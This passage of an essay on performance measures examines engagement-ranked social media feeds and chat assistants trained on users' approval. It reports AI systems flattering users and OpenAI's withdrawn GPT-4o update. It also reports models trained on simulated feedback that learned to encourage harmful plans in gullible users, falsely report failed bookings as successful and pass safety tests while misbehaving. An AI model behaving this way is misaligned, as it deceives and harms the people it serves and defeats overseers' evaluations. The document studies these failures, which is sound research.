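The feed puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.30. A political insult with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 6 percent chance of a reply scores 0.65, so the user sees the insult first. The reply may well be furious, but it adds as much to the score as a friendly one.

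A social media company tries a new version of its ranking algorithm on a random group of users and tends to keep it if they use the platform more. The algorithm isn't paid, but this is the same kind of selection as promoting the best-rated lecturers.

### A user with two systems

The argument for ranking feeds by clicks is that people click on what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the company only wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users' behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

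The user in the model has an impulsive system and a reflective one. The reflective system decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the visit is likely to last. The impulsive system reacts only to the current post. If that post hooks it, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective system decides. The outcome depends on four quantities:

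- *v* is the average value of a post while the reflective system is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done instead in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective system wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive system.

The user wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Later posts have no value to the reflective system, but the user keeps scrolling until one fails to hook the impulsive system, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. This gives

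posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose a post is worth 2, the user's time is worth 1 per post, and *q* is 0.9, so the user wants ten posts. The table shows what happens as the company makes the feed harder to put down.

| Chance that a post hooks the user (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
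|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Each unwanted post makes the session one post longer and takes one unit of the user's time. Adding more of them raises engagement until the visit is worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point, the user quits and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. This would fit experiments they cite, in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

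A feed can also increase engagement while reducing the user's benefit without any impulsive scrolling. Suppose someone could learn to poach an egg from five clips worth 4 each, for a net benefit of 15. If the platform stretches the lesson to twelve clips worth 2 each, the session more than doubles in length and the net benefit falls to 12. By the paper's theorem, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best one, it must either trigger impulsive scrolling more often or take longer to deliver posts of lower value.

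More hooking can help users, since gripping posts are often more enjoyable too. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of a post from 2 to 2.2, the session would grow from 10 to 11 posts and the benefit from 10 to 11. If value kept rising at the same rate, a *p* of 0.9 would raise it to 2.36 and lengthen the session to 19 posts, but the benefit would fall to 4.6. A company that measured only engagement would count both increases in *p* as improvements.

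The model may understate the harm feeds do, because it assumes that the reflective system correctly predicts how long a visit will last. Under that assumption, no feed can leave a user worse off on average than having no feed. People who expect to look for only five minutes but stay longer do not have this protection.

### What usage can show

A company cannot tell from session length which kind of feed it has. For example, two feeds might both have posts worth 6 each, with *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5 on the first feed and these values swapped on the second. Sessions on both feeds average 11 posts, with the same mix of short and long sessions, because *p* and *q* affect session length in the same way. But a user gains 49 from a visit to the first feed and only 1 from a visit to the second.

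The company can learn more from other records. The reflective system decides whether to open the app, so longer sessions with fewer visitors are a warning sign. The company can also suggest a break. If many users leave then, the impulsive system was probably keeping them there. Or it can ask users after each visit how satisfied they were. In the example, satisfaction would rise with session length on the first feed, but on the second it would fall once sessions passed a certain length.

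All of these methods require an assumption about what the behaviour means. A user who leaves at a break may have run out of time. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a designer cannot draw such conclusions from the data alone. Platforms can ask users more directly through surveys, but these produce far less data than clicks do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describes the quantity and quality of such data as a major obstacle. It also argues that platforms could gain a lot from using more of it.

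### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension hid each person's feed and recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, as Twitter's chronological feed would have shown them. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

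The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets picked by the algorithm differed from those in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The researchers asked about the other political side only for political tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
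| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers also felt slightly more sad, anxious and happy after reading the algorithm's tweets. The researchers had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants its users to come back in a good mood.

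Users said they liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, so by their account the ranking did not backfire overall. It did backfire for political tweets, where they wanted the algorithm's selections less than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the company's measure rose even though users thought the political part of the feed was worse.

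Participants rated about twenty tweets one by one, whereas a real user scrolls past many. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their own politics may have affected whether they judged a tweet to be angry or hostile, but the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed contained less anger, sadness and hostility than the algorithm's feed, and its tweets left readers happier.

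Part of that improvement follows from the method. Readers who are annoyed by a tweet are likely both to report anger and to reject the tweet, so removing rejected tweets will lower the average anger. The comparison shows that the same twenty tweets could make a calmer feed, but it doesn't show how people would feel after using one for a month.

The new feed also had a political drawback. It was less partisan mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not clearly differ from those under Twitter's algorithm. A platform that adopted this ranking might please its users but show them less from people they disagree with.

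The extra tilt towards the reader's own side may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without that tilt. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), news feeds that young adults curated themselves contained about as much content from across the political spectrum as a feed that maximised engagement. The pool of posts probably matters. An engagement algorithm had already picked half of the tweets in the Twitter pool, so that pool may have held few polite tweets from the other side.

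### Do clicks show what people really want?

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that clicks show what people want and that the surveys are misleading, because people answer them with what they would like to be seen wanting. Saying that you want calm, informative posts is easy and sounds good, while reading a post takes time that you could have spent on something else.

Some evidence supports this. The Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so their clicks did contain information about what they wanted. Later studies of extreme YouTube channels found that many viewers arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people there. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which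 personalised rankings benefited consumers much more than a single list of bestsellers. However, economists usually estimate such benefits from people's choices, which assumes that those choices show what is good for them.

The number of people who use the ranked feed is weaker support, because that feed was the default on X (formerly Twitter) and many people never change a default. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that 76 percent of their participants were using it when the experiment began.

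Users' survey answers in the Twitter audit seem fairly frank, which is evidence against the claim that people answer surveys to make themselves look good. Someone who wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected attacks on political opponents, but the feed built from users' answers kept nearly all of those attacks. People also use at least some of what they ask for. In *Compass* (2026), a field study of video feeds, users whose feeds followed their instructions more closely spent a larger share of their viewing time on the kinds of videos they had requested. Those feeds also contained more such videos, so the result shows only that people did not skip them.

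What users say they want still depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to the standard one in 48 percent of cases and the standard one in 29 percent. When participants used a structured form instead, the split was 33 to 28, a difference that could be due to chance. A ranking system scored on survey answers could also learn to please users in the moment, as can happen with assistants trained on approval.

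The evidence suggests that clicks are a decent guide to what people want from most of a feed but a poor one for politics. A reply to an infuriating post shows that it got the user's attention, but in the audit users often didn't want such posts in their feeds.

### Does the feed change its users?

The audit covers only which posts the ranking selects and how people feel straight after reading them. Lasting effects on users are harder to establish, and the first large experiments found no sign of any. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Those users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Experiments that limited reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

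Three more recent experiments did find changes. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people on X for a week. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. These rankings promoted posts that were constructive, likely to appeal to both parties, or from reliable news sources. The table below includes the Meta experiment for comparison and shows feelings towards a party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

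| Change to the feed | Engagement | Users' attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: from ranked to chronological | Fell | No detectable change |
| X, 2023: from chronological to ranked | Rose | More conservative views on policy and current events; no clear change in hostility between parties |
| X, 2023: from ranked to chronological | No clear change | No clear change |
| X, 2024: fewer hostile political posts | No clear change | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
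| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–2025: five alternative rankings | Fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit, rose slightly on X | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The 2023 experiment suggests a reason for the earlier null results. Of the people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one, 25 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who moved also began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they returned to the chronological feed. An experiment that only turns a ranked feed off would miss this effect. The algorithm may also have introduced users in the Twitter audit to some of the accounts they followed, so the chronological feed in that audit can't be treated as purely a record of their own choices.

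The asymmetry may have another explanation. Only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who deliberately choose it may react differently to a ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not rule out differences in personality.

Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and only 11 percent came from news organisations, compared with 27 percent in the chronological feed. Conservative posts gained more from the ranking than liberal ones, but that result comes from one platform in one summer and may depend on its owner's preferences, so it does not show that engagement ranking makes people conservative in general. Neither switching to the ranked feed nor switching away from it clearly affected how satisfied users were with their lives.

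In the other two experiments, the researchers chose what to promote or demote, so the results show that a feed's content can change people but don't show that ranking by engagement does. The emotional effects in the one-week experiment were also brief. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This may be consistent with the audit, in which the algorithm favoured angry political tweets, because the posts came from feeds that X's algorithm had already ranked. If the algorithm shows moderate posts only when they are unusually engaging, the moderate posts in the feed will look as engaging as the hostile ones.

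The six-month experiment shows how hard it is to choose a better measure than engagement. The new rankings reduced hostility a little, but users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being and knowledge of the news did not clearly change. Only two of the rankings clearly reduced hostility on their own. One of these added reliable news, and it was also one of the two rankings that worsened users' experiences most. A company that rewarded its algorithm for user satisfaction might therefore have rejected that ranking. People spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X with the new rankings, so X's own algorithm had evidently not maximised their time there.

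All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people or a small share of a platform's users, while everyone else kept posting for the usual algorithm. If a platform changed the ranking for everybody, politicians and other frequent posters would have a reason to write differently. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate the effect of giving every user a chronological feed. In its simulations, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, though it rose in about a third of the runs, and the debate became less divided into separate camps. These predictions still need testing on real users, which only the platforms can do.

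## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

A chat assistant writes a new answer for each user, so training it on users' reactions changes the answers themselves, whereas a social media feed can only rank posts that people have already written. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly by rewarding it for good ratings from users. People who tried the update before its release liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users, fed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

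### How ratings entered GPT-4o's training

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI's engineers combine several reward signals in reinforcement learning and decide how much each one counts. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

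The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

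A signal can lose its influence without becoming any less accurate. OpenAI did not publish its weights, but suppose the total score is

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

and a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal still favours the frank one. Now suppose that two changes to the training each raise the effective weight of approval from zero to 0.2. An engineer who tests either change alone will find nothing wrong, but both together make flattery the better strategy.

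It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first account, OpenAI said it generally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but in the second it described them as an additional reward signal in this update. Both could be true if ratings had previously influenced training in some other way. OpenAI also gave a simpler diagnosis in the first account, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

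### Good test results and testers' doubts

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI tried it on a sample of users, as social media companies do with changes to their feeds. The only warning came from the experts who chat with each new model before launch. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

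The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a second measure, the share of users who came back each day or week. The reporters and their colleagues at *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that this measure had become important inside the company by April 2025. Engineers had prepared many versions of the update. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's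 tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

If this account is right, users' approval influenced the update twice. Ratings helped train the candidate versions, and then ratings and return visits helped decide which one to release. Dropping thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would have removed only the first influence. A developer that makes many versions and keeps the one users return to most can end up with a flattering assistant even if no reward signal in training measures approval.

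An OpenAI spokesperson defended the use of return visits, telling the newspaper that they show ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable for someone who returns with another spreadsheet problem, and in the model of social media feeds, too, the user's reflective side decides to open the app. But a person may also deliberately return to an adviser who always agrees with them, and OpenAI cannot distinguish the two kinds of return by counting visits.

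The public reacted differently from the test group. OpenAI's most vocal users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. These critics may have been unusual, or flattery may be easier to recognise in other people's conversations. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant has some reason to believe it, but less reason after seeing the soggy cereal café get similar praise.

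The withdrawal did not fully undo the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version. The company kept that version because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier ones.

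OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its approval process for updates and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and start using feedback in a way that favoured long-term satisfaction. Users would be able to choose among several default personalities.

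### Training on simulated users

The April update combined several changes, so it doesn't show what training on ratings does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of that training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models instead of real people as the users.

The researchers started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. The simulated users talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to do something harmful, or raised political questions. In each round, the model answered, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made well-rated answers more likely. The training method needed only ratings of single answers, which a company gets from its users for free.

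In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that could reward bad behaviour. The model began to behave badly within a few rounds. It encouraged users in harmful plans, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, which the users could not check. The researchers repeated the training with models from another family, some more than three times as large, and again found a large increase in harmful behaviour.

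Real users are unlikely to all reward such answers, so the researchers then made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Short backgrounds described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and support their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions did not have to mention gullibility, as long as the model could detect some difference between the two groups.

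A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 90 percent of ordinary users and 20 percent of susceptible users give good advice a thumbs-up, while 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of susceptible users give harmful encouragement a thumbs-up.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up overall, if 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 88.6% |
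| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90.0% |

If the model had to treat all users alike, training on ratings would favour good advice by a wide margin. Once it can tell users apart, it gains another 1.4 percentage points by treating susceptible users badly, which a developer watching the average would see as a slight improvement.

The safeguards only partly worked. The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour decreased little, but the model did better on standard safety tests and so looked safer than it was. They also had another model review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped inventing successful bookings and started to talk users out of booking, which the reviewing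 model was less likely to recognise as harmful.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The bad behaviour was targeted, and a general test rarely contains the cues that set it off. A developer could look for it in conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators usually don't have them.

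The experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers and the model can identify those users, but not how many real users are like this. In one of the four settings, the simulated users had a good experience after doing something harmful and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. These models were also trained mainly on approval, whereas a commercial developer would combine ratings with other signals.

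Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and cannot adapt to them. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and programming questions were correct.

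### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how agreeable advice on personal conflicts affects people. They first put 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and recorded how often the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

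Across three sets of material, the models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. The gap was 48 percent on general requests for advice. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the user in 51 percent of the cases in which the community had judged the user to be wrong. On statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts, they affirmed the act in 47 percent of cases. The 49 percent is probably an average gap in percentage points, because a relative increase cannot be calculated from the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

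Two features of the method make these rates look worse than they would in ordinary use. First, the researchers chose Reddit posts in which the community had condemned the poster, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the community would appear too lenient, though they found similar results with other human judges. Second, the rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor disapproved. A typical model seems to have taken a clear position on only about 29 percent of the general questions and 22 percent of the harmful statements. If so, it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements, which is still a lot for statements about acts such as forging a signature or lying to a colleague.

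In three experiments, the researchers randomly gave people either sycophantic or critical advice. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side wrong, and read one reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how average answers after sycophantic advice differed from those after critical advice.

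| | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical advice, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic advice. Yet participants rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9 to 15 percent higher. They also trusted its source more and, in the live chat, were 13 percent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would select for the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

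Participants thought less of a reply when it was labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. A warmer tone made no clear difference to a reply's influence either. People who considered the adviser objective were influenced more, and participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Like the students who overestimated how much they had learned with a chatbot, they could not easily tell how the help was affecting them.

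How harmful this is depends on who was in the right. The harm is clearer in the imagined disputes, because many outsiders had judged the person to be wrong, but the participants were only playing a part. In the live chats they had a real stake, but nobody outside the conflict had judged who was right. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants may therefore have had nothing to apologise for, and the critical chatbot would have been the one that misled them.

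The experiments also had no neutral adviser for comparison. The researchers tried one, but people tended to take neutral answers as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Participants answered soon after the advice, so the experiments show a change in intentions but not how many people later made up with the other person.

### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

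In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, they used AI models to classify and summarise the conversations. One model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user might form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the assistant, or let it take over personal decisions and messages.

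Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In those conversations, Claude might confirm that a user was the victim of a conspiracy, or make up information. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

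The model's ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could have been rated mild or severe.

The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the user suggested something, Claude agreed, and the user built on the answer. Claude usually did not make up a false belief and talk the user into it. In most groups of such conversations, the claims became more extreme as the exchange went on. Users who wanted moral verdicts or ready-made messages also tended to ask for them directly, and few objected to what they got.

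The researchers also looked for signs in the text that a risk had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that did not fit their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it. Some users made remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

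To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three risks. The picture changed when the text showed that the harm had already happened:

- When users had made moral judgements or taken actions that did not fit their values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average.
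- When users had adopted a false belief, the share was above average.

The difference makes sense, because people who regret a message know something went wrong, while people who believe in a conspiracy think the assistant helped them discover it. Some proposals for better rewards recommend collecting ratings later, which could therefore catch regretted messages but miss conspiracy beliefs.

The comparison does not follow the same people over time, so it cannot show whether users changed their minds about conversations they once liked. Low ratings for conversations with harmful actions are also unsurprising, because regret was one of the signs used to identify those actions. Finally, the ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have given a thumbs-up because Claude was patient or wrote well, and might have liked a franker answer even more.

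### From approval to changed users

The worry is that users approve of flattering answers, training makes these answers more common, and the answers then change the users. The first step has the best support. Participants in the randomised experiments preferred sycophantic advice, ChatGPT users preferred the version that OpenAI later withdrew, and Claude users gave higher ratings to risky conversations. The Claude result could have other causes, but the three sources agree despite using very different methods.

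The GPT-4o update is the main evidence from a product in general use for the second link, from users' ratings to a more sycophantic assistant. OpenAI had access to the training records and little reason to invent a fault in its own methods. But it called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes. The experiments with simulated users show that ratings alone can produce the effect, though only under the conditions the researchers created.

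A test by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the effect depends on how a developer uses people's preferences. They used a model to write 360 conversations in which a user invited the assistant to take over or to confirm a doubtful claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from more answers did not clearly raise or lower the share that took over the user's judgement. This reward model lacked the bias found in users' ratings, but using it did not correct the assistant's existing tendency.

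Sycophancy may also have sources other than ratings. A language model first learns from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had established how much of the problem comes from this stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at several points in training. It tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, agrees with the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. These behaviors may have different causes. For example, a model might give in on facts because of its early training, and praise users because raters liked praise.

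Laboratory studies provide good evidence for the third link, that sycophantic answers change users, at least for a short time. Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. But with hundreds of millions of users, some would have a crisis while using ChatGPT whatever it wrote. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used the chatbot more.

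If flattery changed users so that they approved of it more, training on their approval would produce still more flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic adviser, but nobody observed whether they did. Among the Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Newer models had come out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or people with such problems may have become more likely to leave a rating.

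A developer could test much of this directly. It already gives different versions of its assistant to randomly chosen users, but compares the versions mostly on short-term ratings and usage. If it followed the same users for several months and asked about their beliefs, relationships and regrets, it would learn whether the version with the best ratings had also been good for them.

### Ratings and sycophancy tests since the GPT-4o update

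OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

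Users stayed attached to the older model. In February 2026, OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, which fans had already saved once. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported new protests, partly over the successor's colder personality. A company that judged models only by users' reactions would have had a reason to keep GPT-4o.

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training after the initial stage, and that developers now often also use artificial examples generated from written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Human feedback here includes comparisons by paid raters, so we can't infer from this how much weight developers give to a thumbs-up from an ordinary user.

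Recent models do very well on simple tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method for ethical reasoning, tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and question type. In the other two, the rates were 3.3 and 6.7 percent. The paper takes this as a sign that the tests have become too easy to reveal differences between good models, so it used a harder test of whether a model protects the user's self-image.

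Longer conversations also make the tests harder, because a model that corrects a false claim the first time may still agree with it after an upset user has repeated it for an hour. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy while a user keeps up the pressure over many turns. This is closer to the conversations in which Claude's users built up false beliefs step by step, and to those in which GPT-5 failed to detect a harmful pattern.

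## What the cases share, where they differ, and when performance pay works

In all six cases, the measure depended on people who did not respond as assumed in the usual argument for performance pay. Patients stayed away from cheaper clinics, clients left drug treatment, and students copied answers they needed to work out for themselves. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Measure | Target | Recipient response | Direction | Evidence for the cause |
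|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congolese clinics | Visits and other listed services | Villagers' health | Fewer people used a clinic | Measure fell; target unclear | Random draw of areas: strong for the fall, weak for the reason |
| English drug services | Mainly completed treatment | Recovery | More clients left early or declined to continue | Main measure fell; target unclear | Volunteer areas against the rest of England: moderate |
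| Ugandan health workers | Sales of the remedy | Treated children | Refusals, and perhaps disapproval of selling | Fewer visits and treated children than with free delivery | Random draw of villages, but pay and price changed together |
| Mathematics chatbot | Practice scores | Learning | Students copied answers | Measure rose; target fell | Random groups, but no reward |
| Social media feeds | Clicks, replies, viewing time | What users want and benefit from | Users reacted to political posts they did not want | Measure rose; target fell for political posts | Audit of one platform: moderate for the choice of posts, weak for lasting harm |
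| Chat assistants | Users' approval | Sound advice | Users preferred flattery and grew surer they were right | Measure rose; target fell | Random groups for the effect of advice; simulated users and one product update for the effect of training |

Only the studies in Congo and England compared services paid for results with services under other contracts. For AI assistants, there is evidence for each step from ratings to harm, but no study has followed the same real users through all of them.

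### Three patterns

In Congo and England, payers offered money for visits and completed treatments, and got fewer of them. Both measures may have remained good guides to health and recovery.

With the chatbot, the feeds and the assistants, the measure rose while the target fell. Of the three patterns, only this one fits the usual form of Goodhart's law. It is also the hardest for a payer to notice, and a company that sees approval rising has good reason to reward it more strongly.

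In Uganda, the providers' effort fell, and they visited fewer homes and treated fewer children. Comparing sales between the groups would not have shown this, because the workers who gave the remedy away had no sales. An organisation that tracked only its workers' sales would have seen some income but not the households they had skipped.

One scheme can show more than one pattern. In the English pilot, completions fell, while the rise in reported abstinence may have been misleading.

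### Helpful and pleasing effort

In a simple model of when a reward raises the measure but lowers the target, a provider can put in two kinds of effort. Helpful effort, *h*, such as a tutor explaining a method, raises the measure and the target equally. Pleasing effort, *p*, such as a tutor handing over the answer, raises the measure by *m* and lowers the target by *d* for each unit of effort.

measure = h + m × p

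target = h − d × p

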